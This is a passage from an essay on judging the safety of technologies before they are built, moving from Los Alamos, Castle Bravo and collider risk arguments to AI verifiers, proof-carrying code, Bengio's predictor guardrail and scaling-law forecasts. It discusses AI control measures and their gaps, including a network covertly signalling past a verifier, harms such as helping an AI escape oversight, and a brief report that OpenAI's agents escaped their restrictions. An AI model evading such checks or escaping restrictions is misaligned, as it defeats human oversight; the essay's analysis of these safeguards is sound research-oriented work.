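The order of review and construction is becoming less strict too. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in 2026, would under certain conditions let a company start building once the NRC had accepted its application for review. Another NRC rule, already final, lets applicants rely on earlier government authorisations of demonstration reactors. The evidence for a commercial plant can then come partly from a reactor already built, which is closer to Ball's picture of how people learn whether a technology is safe.

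### Two calculations at Los Alamos

Physicists working on the first atomic bombs had no operating records to judge them by. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. Colleagues soon calculated that this would not happen, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. The best-known written version of the argument, Los Alamos report LA-602 by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, after several bombs had exploded.

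"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" compared the energy that fusion would add to a patch of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Fusion could spread through the atmosphere only if the gains exceeded the losses. Nobody had good measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the paper assumed rates that it considered far too high. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at its narrowest the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could heat the air that much. The paper still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

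Eight years later, weapon designers from the same laboratory expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. When they tested it in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, it yielded 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this miscalculation as an example of a sound theory applied through a faulty model. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce more fuel for fusion during the explosion and treated lithium-7 as almost inert. Under the intense bombardment inside the bomb, lithium-7 also produced fusion fuel, which accounted for most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed one of the crew.

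Both groups were highly skilled and knew that a mistake could kill people, but they were attempting different things. The designers of Castle Bravo needed to predict the yield accurately, and omitting one reaction made their prediction wrong. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that the losses would exceed the gains, so they could use pessimistic values for every uncertain number and check whether the conclusion still held. A limit of this kind is much less sensitive to bad data than a prediction is, though it can still be wrong if the physicists have overlooked an entire process.

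### Colliders and cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that the collisions might destroy the Earth in one of three ways. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet, or a clump of "strange matter" that converted ordinary matter into more of itself. It might also tip empty space into a lower energy state, creating a bubble that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

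Physicists answered with the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions destroyed the bodies they hit, the Moon and the visible stars should no longer exist.

The cosmic-ray argument doesn't apply directly to colliders. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates moves fast and may pass straight through. In a collider, beams collide head-on, so the debris can be almost at rest and has more time to do damage. A 1999 analysis by Dar, De Rújula and colleagues, a key part of RHIC's safety report, addressed this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strange matter they made would gradually slow down, end up in newly forming stars and make those stars explode. Astronomers know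 roughly how often stars explode, and from this the physicists calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year of running RHIC.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed another gap in the argument. Even if such disasters were common and destroyed most planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived, and would see a long history without disaster. People therefore can't infer from the Earth's survival how common such disasters are. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with an estimate of when planets form. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was even lower than the original figure. By then RHIC had been running for five years, and its safety had been judged using the flawed argument.

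The LHC review by Giddings and Mangano (2008) was better protected against mistakes. It focused on black holes and gave several arguments, each covering the case where the earlier ones failed. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have lodged in the Earth long ago without harming it. If they neither evaporate nor stay charged, either they grow too slowly to destroy the Earth within its natural lifetime, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

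Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk and gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, though Mangano once spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The objection to such a small number is that the chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be enormously larger.

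### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this objection into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, it happens either in a world where the argument is sound or in one where it is flawed, so the total probability is the sum of the two:

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A* sound) + P(*X* and *A* flawed)

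The probability of two things both being true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives:

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A* sound) × P(*A* sound) + P(*X* given *A* flawed) × P(*A* flawed)

A safety report gives only P(*X* given *A* sound). Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is one in 1,000, and the risk of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the risk in the report. Nearly all of the total comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so replacing the one in a billion with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would barely change it.

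Arguments may go wrong more often than one time in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which between one biomedical paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew of radioactivity. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. Ord and colleagues' example of a calculation error is the Mars probe that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Such errors are more likely in long arguments. The strange-matter analysis for RHIC had about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would make the chance of at least one error about 0.3%, far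 above the risk the analysis was meant to establish.

"Probing the Improbable" worked backwards from the level of risk people might accept from the LHC. If the limit is an expected 1,000 deaths and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster must stay below about one in 6.5 million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality were flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. The paper found no basis for assuming a figure that low and called for further analysis. The LHC has since run for years without disaster, though by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

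A mistake could also mean that the risk is lower than the report claims, but an estimate already close to zero can rise much further than it can fall. According to the paper, the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Nobody knows of a way in which it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel. The paper also applies the formula to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that its argument is wrong and people should take the one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

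The formula's weak point is its estimate of the risk if the safety argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. A flawed safety argument does not make the technology itself dangerous, as the RHIC case illustrates. The formula is most useful for showing where effort would help. Adding a second, independent argument with its own one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed would reduce the chance that both are flawed to one in a million. But it is hard to make the arguments independent when the same experts write both and rely on the same theories.

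### What carries over to AI

These assessments depended on known physics, data on components, a fixed design and, for the colliders, a natural precedent. AI developers have much less of each.

The same laws govern nuclear reactions in a laboratory and in a bomb. AI developers know their training procedure exactly, because they wrote it, but they have no established theory that predicts what a network trained this way will do in every situation. Without one, they cannot easily set a limit like the one in LA-602, because they don't know which quantities to estimate pessimistically.

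A pump manufacturer can test 1,000 pumps and count the failures. A network's parameters, however, don't wear out, and the failures people fear from AI look more like the Tesla crash, in which everything worked as built. Developers can measure how often a filter misses a dangerous request, but that rate depends on who is trying to get past it, and the NRC left deliberate attack out of its safety goals because it had no way to measure it. Copies of a model also share its flaws, so using one copy to check another is a bit like adding a second diesel generator that draws from the same tank of bad fuel.

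Inspectors can compare a finished reactor with the drawings the NRC approved. An AI developer can choose the code, the data and the amount of computing power before training, but no one has a specification to check the trained parameters against.

Collisions like those in a collider have occurred in nature countless times, but there is no record of a superintelligence. The closest precedent is perhaps the arrival of humans, which harmed many less intelligent species.

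Ball argues that the analogy misleads mainly because AI systems can be general. A reactor analysis can end every path at one event, damage to the core, but a general AI system has no single equivalent. Ball also predicted that a regulator with powers broad enough for such systems would come under pressure to forbid job losses, and that established businesses would use it "as a cudgel" against competition from AI. The nuclear record also supports Ball, because engineers first learned much of what they now work out on paper from reactors that already existed. American companies had been running reactors for years by the time Rasmussen's team produced their study, and the NRC later added rules on hazards, such as a total loss of power, that operating experience had shown to be important.

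*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the opposite case by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 over the objections of engineers who feared that a seal would fail. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, and the paper treats the lack of objective probabilities for AI as a difference of degree. It argues that people who have to choose must use rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to ignore AI risk until it can be measured, but the difference of degree matters, because the *Challenger* engineers were worried about a specific part and had seen damage to the same seals on earlier flights.

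The flawed-argument formula is easier to apply to AI than the risk figures are, because it needs no physics. Ball puts the chance of a deadly AI takeover at 0.01%. If there is a one-in-ten chance that his reasoning is wrong, and a one-in-ten risk of disaster in that case (both figures are invented), the total risk is about 1%, a hundred times his estimate. The same formula would lower Tegmark's 90%, since most errors in an argument for near-certain disaster overstate the risk.

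With estimates this rough, limiting the damage if the safety argument is wrong may achieve more than refining the argument. Reactor designers do this with a containment building around the core. The NRC's advisers wanted it to prevent a large release in at least nine core melts out of ten. At Three Mile Island, half the core melted, but the containment held and little radioactive material escaped. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped restrictions that were meant to serve a similar purpose.

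## Arguing for safety from the design itself

No established theory predicts what a trained network will do, so some researchers want a design whose safety does not depend on predicting the network. Engineers can complete the safety argument before training the model if it relies only on parts they understand. One proposal is to put a checker between the AI and the world. Another is to train an AI that makes predictions but has no goals of its own.

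### A checker between the AI and the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings that predicts what could happen next, given the present situation and an action the AI proposes. The safety specification classifies a possible course of events as acceptable or unacceptable, and can also limit how probable an unacceptable one may be. The verifier uses the world model and the specification to produce either a proof that the proposed action meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it won't. If the verifier can produce neither, the AI isn't allowed to act.

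Suppose a neural network controls the heater in a chemical tank. (All figures in this example are invented.) The specification is that the temperature must never exceed 50°C. Once a minute, the network proposes a heater setting *u* between 0 and 4. The engineers can't predict the temperature exactly, because the tank loses heat faster in cold weather. Their world model predicts only that over the next minute, the temperature will change steadily by between *u* − 3 and *u* − 1 degrees.

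The verifier approves a setting *u* only if the current temperature plus *u* − 1 is at most 50. At 48 degrees, a setting of 3 could bring the tank to 50 at most, so it passes. A setting of 4 could bring it to 51, so the verifier rejects it and a simple backup controller turns the heater off. With the heater off, the temperature falls by at least one degree. So if the tank is at or below 50 degrees now, it will be at or below 50 a minute from now, whichever controller sets the heater. The same reasoning applies to every later minute.

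This proof does not depend on the network, so the tank won't overheat whether the network's outputs are excellent, useless or deliberately harmful. The engineers could finish the proof before anyone trained the network, so for this one task they don't have to build the network to test whether it is safe.

The world model doesn't have to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the programme, distinguishes a precise model from a sound one. A sound model may leave a great deal open, as long as nothing in it is false. The range for the tank is sound if the real change in temperature always falls within it.

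The guarantee covers only what is in the specification. The network could use the pattern of heater settings to send a message to another machine, and the verifier would approve the settings as long as the tank stayed cool. The guarantee also holds only while the world model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 100,000 per minute, the tank is safe for a day with a probability of at least 98.6%. For a year, the guaranteed minimum is only about 0.5%. Designers can therefore add a monitor that compares the real temperatures with the model's predictions and hands control to the backup if the two differ.

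Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantees. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and a standard set of tests is level 2. They want at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much it has not yet covered.

### Software that comes with a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would go further and usually replace the network itself. AI systems would discover useful algorithms and write them as ordinary software, together with a formal proof that the software meets its specification, an approach called proof-carrying code. Powerful computer chips would run only code with an acceptable proof.

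The plan works because proofs are much easier to check than to find. Finding one can mean searching through an enormous number of candidates, but one program checks proofs with 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write both the software and the proof, because no AI, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of something false. They would still have to trust the checker, the hardware and the specification.

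Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of this software will not be neural networks, whose inner workings look "far too messy" to verify easily. A person or a machine must then turn what a network has learned into readable code. They concede that an AI may need to be an AGI before it can do this for itself. That could be too late, because the safety method would become available only after the dangerous system exists, which is the original circular problem. They propose instead that a separate AI analyse the network from outside.

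They also argue that proof is the only path to safety. Kurt Gödel showed that any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. So if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find it. This doesn't establish that proof is the only path, because people can fail to find a proof that exists, and an attack that is possible in principle may be impossible in practice, as when guessing a password would take longer than the age of the universe. Conversely, a proof can't exclude attacks that its model of the hardware leaves out, such as rowhammer.

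### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A result in computer science seems to rule out judging a system's safety from its design. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever, a question known as the halting problem. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) uses this result to argue that no program can tell in every case whether another will harm people.

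The proof assumes a harm checker that is always right. For any program *T*, we can write a new program that first runs *T* in isolation, where it can do no damage, and then does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful action only if *T* stops, so the checker's verdict on it would determine whether *T* stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every *T*, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

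Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide in every case whether another program has such a property. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that there can't be a general test for superintelligence either.

These theorems are about deciding *every* case, and particular cases can be easy. A program that only prints "hello", for example, will clearly stop. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that Turing's result does not rule out an algorithm that answers for some inputs. A checker can answer "don't know" in the hard cases, provided that the developer treats that answer as a refusal to approve the program. Developers can then write programs simple enough, or well enough organised, for the checker to approve.

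In the tank example, the verifier checks each setting as it arrives, and if none arrives in time, the backup turns the heater off. The verifier doesn't have to analyse the network's program, so this works even if nobody can predict what the network will do next.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that restricting the class of programs can't help, because a superintelligence able to solve problems like epidemics and poverty would have to be able to run any program and take the state of the world as input. But their theorem doesn't prove that useful systems need these abilities, and a system that can run any program can still have a checker on its outputs. The theorem does rule out a universal test that could correctly judge whether any finished AI is safe. A regulator who wanted proof of safety would therefore have to make developers build systems that can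 be proved safe, which fits Tegmark's view that the burden should be on the maker.

### Whether the model fits the world

Even if a proof is possible in theory, it may be too hard to produce or too narrow to be useful. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part design only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson notes that the engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but none that the spacecraft would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

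Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because a regulator can challenge a written assumption. They also argue that an AI could carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if it could predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because it suggests that an accurate model could exist inside a powerful AI, but not that people could read or check it.

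People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest allowing for a set of things each person might do. This helps keep the model sound but can make it useless. If the engineers allowed for the tank warming by up to 60 degrees a minute, the verifier would never let the network turn the heater on. Similarly, if a world model allowed for everything people might do with a chatbot's answers, the verifier might never let the chatbot answer.

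Harm is also hard to specify. To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the verifier would need a detailed model of the user's life. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. Developers could use a measurable stand-in for harm, but such measures tend to fail when a capable system optimises for them.

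The programme's answer is partly to start with easier jobs whose requirements are fairly clear, such as preventing a DNA synthesiser from making certain pathogens or blocking computer logins without the right password. A whole system can also be easier to specify than its parts. Engineers can require that a self-driving car avoid collisions without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. But general-purpose assistants and agents have no comparable specification, and the leading AI companies do not build them this way.

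The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that even a correct proof would last. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his warning that it might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories of physics are already accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that the specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. Missing data seems to be a bigger problem than gaps in physics, since they acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic without data about human cells.

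### What engineers had verified by 2026

Engineers have proved properties of real software. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, attackers spent a long time trying to break into systems with formally verified components, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the components withstood the attacks. But proofs have historically required disproportionately more work as systems get larger.

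Nora Ammann directs a British government programme that set out to do the same for systems controlled by AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed it with £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers".

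The programme has since moved away from that plan. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it stopped funding specialised AI for this work because the leading general models were likely to gain the necessary abilities anyway, and moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It then cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems to concentrate on cybersecurity, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced so fast that the programme could no longer assume high-risk models would be kept from open release. In May 2026 Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

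Hardening software against attack is worth doing, and will matter more as AI gets better at hacking. But it protects people from AI systems that nobody has proved safe, which is a more modest aim than proving the systems safe in advance.

AI has made proofs much easier to find. Tegmark and Omohundro report that a system from OpenAI proved 56.5% of the theorems in a standard library in 2020, and one from Meta proved 82.6% two years later. By 2025 general models were improving so quickly that ARIA saw little point in training its own. There is less evidence on how much this reduces the effort of verifying a whole system. Ammann describes reducing that effort as the programme's aim, and in its 2026 call for proposals ARIA invited teams to find out how ambitious a security-critical system they could now verify.

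Even if proofs took no effort, people would still have to get the specification and the world model right, and Ammann expects those to be the main things they have to trust. For example, an AI could prove the tank safe in moments, but somebody would still have to find out how fast the tank can really warm up.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

An AI could supply the world model too, if people could trust its predictions. But an AI with goals might understate a risk to achieve them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training process meant to produce a predictor with no such goals. It would answer a question by estimating the probability that a statement is true. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach by starting with broad assumptions and updating them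 on all the evidence in the training data.

Before training, a program labels the data. It marks direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody made a claim. For example, "The Earth is flat" would become a record that a certain source said so on a certain date. The predictor is then trained to explain why people say things, including why they express goals or tell lies, and is not rewarded for imitating them.

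Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. This rules out reinforcement learning towards future outcomes, and even choosing between versions of the predictor by how well they did after release. Ordinary software also uses the predictor as a guardrail on its own answers. The software withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

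The safety argument has three parts. First, it covers only harms, such as helping an AI escape human oversight, that would take many coordinated errors or very large ones. The guardrail would have to miss the danger repeatedly, in a way that served the same plan. Second, predictors with such a pattern of errors are rare, even among predictors that are equally inaccurate overall. Third, training should not favour these rare predictors, because it never rewards the harm they would cause.

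The central theorem combines these into a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. All the possible predictors at the start of training are sorted into bands by their overall error, and *R* is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any band. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within any band. At any point in training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most *C* × *R*, and so is the average over all the bands. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If *C* were a trillion, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

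The algebra is sound, so the result depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are, but have not shown this for any specific case, and neither number can be calculated directly in practice. They illustrate the scale with a hypothetical mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail made 100 mistakes with each. If each mistake had a one-in-100 chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

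Bengio and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't assume a predictor's mistakes are independent. That would be a poor assumption, because all of a predictor's answers come from the same parameters, so its mistakes can have a common cause. A predictor that generally underestimated slow manipulation might make all 10,000 mistakes. They expect errors this broad to put a predictor in a different band, but *R* comes from the worst band, so dangerous predictors must be rare in every band.

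The argument also assumes that even the ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. A long series of answers could add up to serious harm even if each one stayed within the limit. The theorem also measures danger by the ideal predictor's own estimates, so if the training data don't reveal a hazard, a predictor can count as safe and still cause a disaster. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

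Still, this is a serious attempt to judge safety in advance, because developers can inspect the data and the training rules before they train anything. Bengio and colleagues also propose testing the argument by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar overall error. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, though finding none would not prove it. Because the test requires trained predictors, anyone who wanted the answer before building a very powerful one would have to experiment on weaker versions.

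## Forecasting what a planned model will be able to do

The leading companies do not build systems whose safety follows from the design, so anyone assessing their next model has to estimate how capable it will be. Before training starts, a developer knows how much computing power it plans to spend and roughly what data it will use. Forecasters get from there to an ability, such as breaking into a bank's computers, in three steps. They predict the model's log-perplexity from the computing power, its test scores from the log-perplexity, and its performance in real work from the test scores. (These forecasts cover only capability, not propensity.)

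### From computing power to prediction error

A model's log-perplexity (its prediction error, or loss for short) falls so regularly as models grow that researchers can fit a formula to it, known as a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text:

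L(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to trade the size of the network against the amount of data.

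Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that companies were building networks too large for their data. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing power as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher.

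But their constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), of the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. It had also produced margins of error so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify them.

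| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| *a* | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| *b* | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Predicted loss with 100 times the computing power | 1.806 | 1.886 |

The corrected prediction for Chinchilla adds two terms to *E*. The first is 482.01 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.3478, which is 0.082. The second is 2,085.43 divided by 1.4 trillion to the power 0.3658, which is 0.075. The predicted loss is therefore 1.974. A planned model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would need 100 times the computing power. Its two terms would shrink to 0.037 and 0.032, giving a predicted loss of 1.886.

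With the original constants, the formula predicts 1.806 for the planned model. The two forecasts differ by 0.080, almost as much as the whole improvement of 0.088 that the formula predicts with the corrected constants. Yet both fits use the same formula and largely the same training runs.

Forecasts become less accurate the further they extend beyond the models used to fit them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on models trained with up to 1,024 times the computing power of those used to fit it. Even with the best fitting method for the formula, its average error rose from under 1% of the loss to about 9%. *Skaling* (2026) reports a smaller increase, with errors about three to seven times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that choices about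 training and curve fitting can change a study's conclusions, and that papers often omit the details needed to check those conclusions.

A developer with good data of its own can do much better. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes an accurate forecast of the model's loss on the company's own computer code, based only on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

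But even a perfect forecast of a model's loss doesn't show what the model will be able to do. A loss of 1.974 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 13.9%, and a loss of 1.886 means a probability of 15.2%. Nobody can tell from those figures whether either model could find a flaw in a bank's software.

### From prediction error to test scores

To turn loss into a test score, forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of existing models. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual form, which is equivalent to:

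Score = *c* + *h* × σ(*k* × (*m* − *L*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *c* is the score a model would get by guessing, *h* is the most it can gain above that, *m* is the loss at which it has gained half of *h*, and *k* sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose every question has four possible answers, so that *c* is 25% and *h* is 75%, and let *m* be 1.90 and *k* be 40 (these figures are invented). Models with losses of 2.00 and 1.974 score 26% and 29%, barely better than guessing. The planned model, with a predicted loss of 1.886, is forecast to score 73%. If its loss turns out to be 0.02 higher, it scores 58%, so a 1% error in the predicted loss produces a 15-point error in the predicted score. The forecasters also have to estimate *m* from models that all score close to 25%, where the curve is almost flat and a little noise can hide the start of the rise.

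Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some arithmetic problems, models scored close to zero up to a certain size and then improved steeply. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that the larger ones would also score close to zero.

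Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, only a perfect answer counts, and the model gets each token right with the same independent probability. As that probability rises from 50% to 80%, 90% and 99%, the score rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%. A test that gave credit for each correct token would have shown the model's steady improvement.

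This is good advice for forecasters, but the jump can still be dangerous. A cyberattack often fails if one step is wrong, so a small improvement can turn failure into success. All-or-nothing marking is closer to what matters for safety, while partial credit gives earlier warning. Some abilities jump even under more lenient marking.

OpenAI used a smoother measure of this kind for GPT-4. Its engineers used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how often it would solve a set of short programming problems. The forecasts were mostly good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The engineers had left out the 15 hardest problems, and the hard end of a test is usually what matters for dangerous abilities. The GPT-4 Technical Report also describes a test on which larger models had been getting worse, where models had to judge whether a bet had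 been wise given the odds at the time, whatever the outcome. GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues compared dozens of models that other people had already trained. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, so a few numbers can summarise a model's general ability. Within a family of models, these numbers rise steadily with the computing power used in training. The team predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler tests. This is useful when agent tests are expensive, but the prediction could only be made after GPT-4 was built, because it relied on GPT-4's own test results.

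### How often the fit holds

A later paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. Scoring a question takes several steps. Testers start with the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, convert it into a probability, compare that with the probabilities of the wrong answers on offer, and mark the question right or wrong. The relationship between these measures and computing power weakened from step to step.

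Much of the difficulty in forecasting a model's score comes from the fact that the score depends on how the probability of the right answer compares with those of the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and a tempting wrong one 5%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability but gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities a model will give to particular wrong answers, and its overall loss is little help with that.

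In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) measured how often the second step works. They re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend. On one test, measuring loss on a different collection of text reversed which training data looked better.

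They also compared two projects that had used ten of the same tests, and they give three examples of tests on which the scores followed different patterns. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one project but improved steadily in the other, where the questions had more answer choices. This evidence comes from only two projects, one of which used models with at most a billion parameters, so the 39% may not apply to frontier models. Still, a forecaster can't assume that scores on a test will be predictable just because scores on a similar test were.

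According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a model's loss closely tracks its ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even if the size and design of the network change. This is fairly encouraging for forecasting, but developers change the data on purpose. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) expects some future gains to come from working out how much computer code to include.

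*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that replaces the usual formula and forecasts a model's accuracy from its loss and earlier scores. Across 66 tests, the forecasts missed by 1.99 percentage points on average, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. The method needs scores from a model already in training, so it could help a developer decide whether to pause a training run but not whether to start one.

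### From test scores to real work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports test results in a unit that is easier to relate to real jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve of the model's success rate against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

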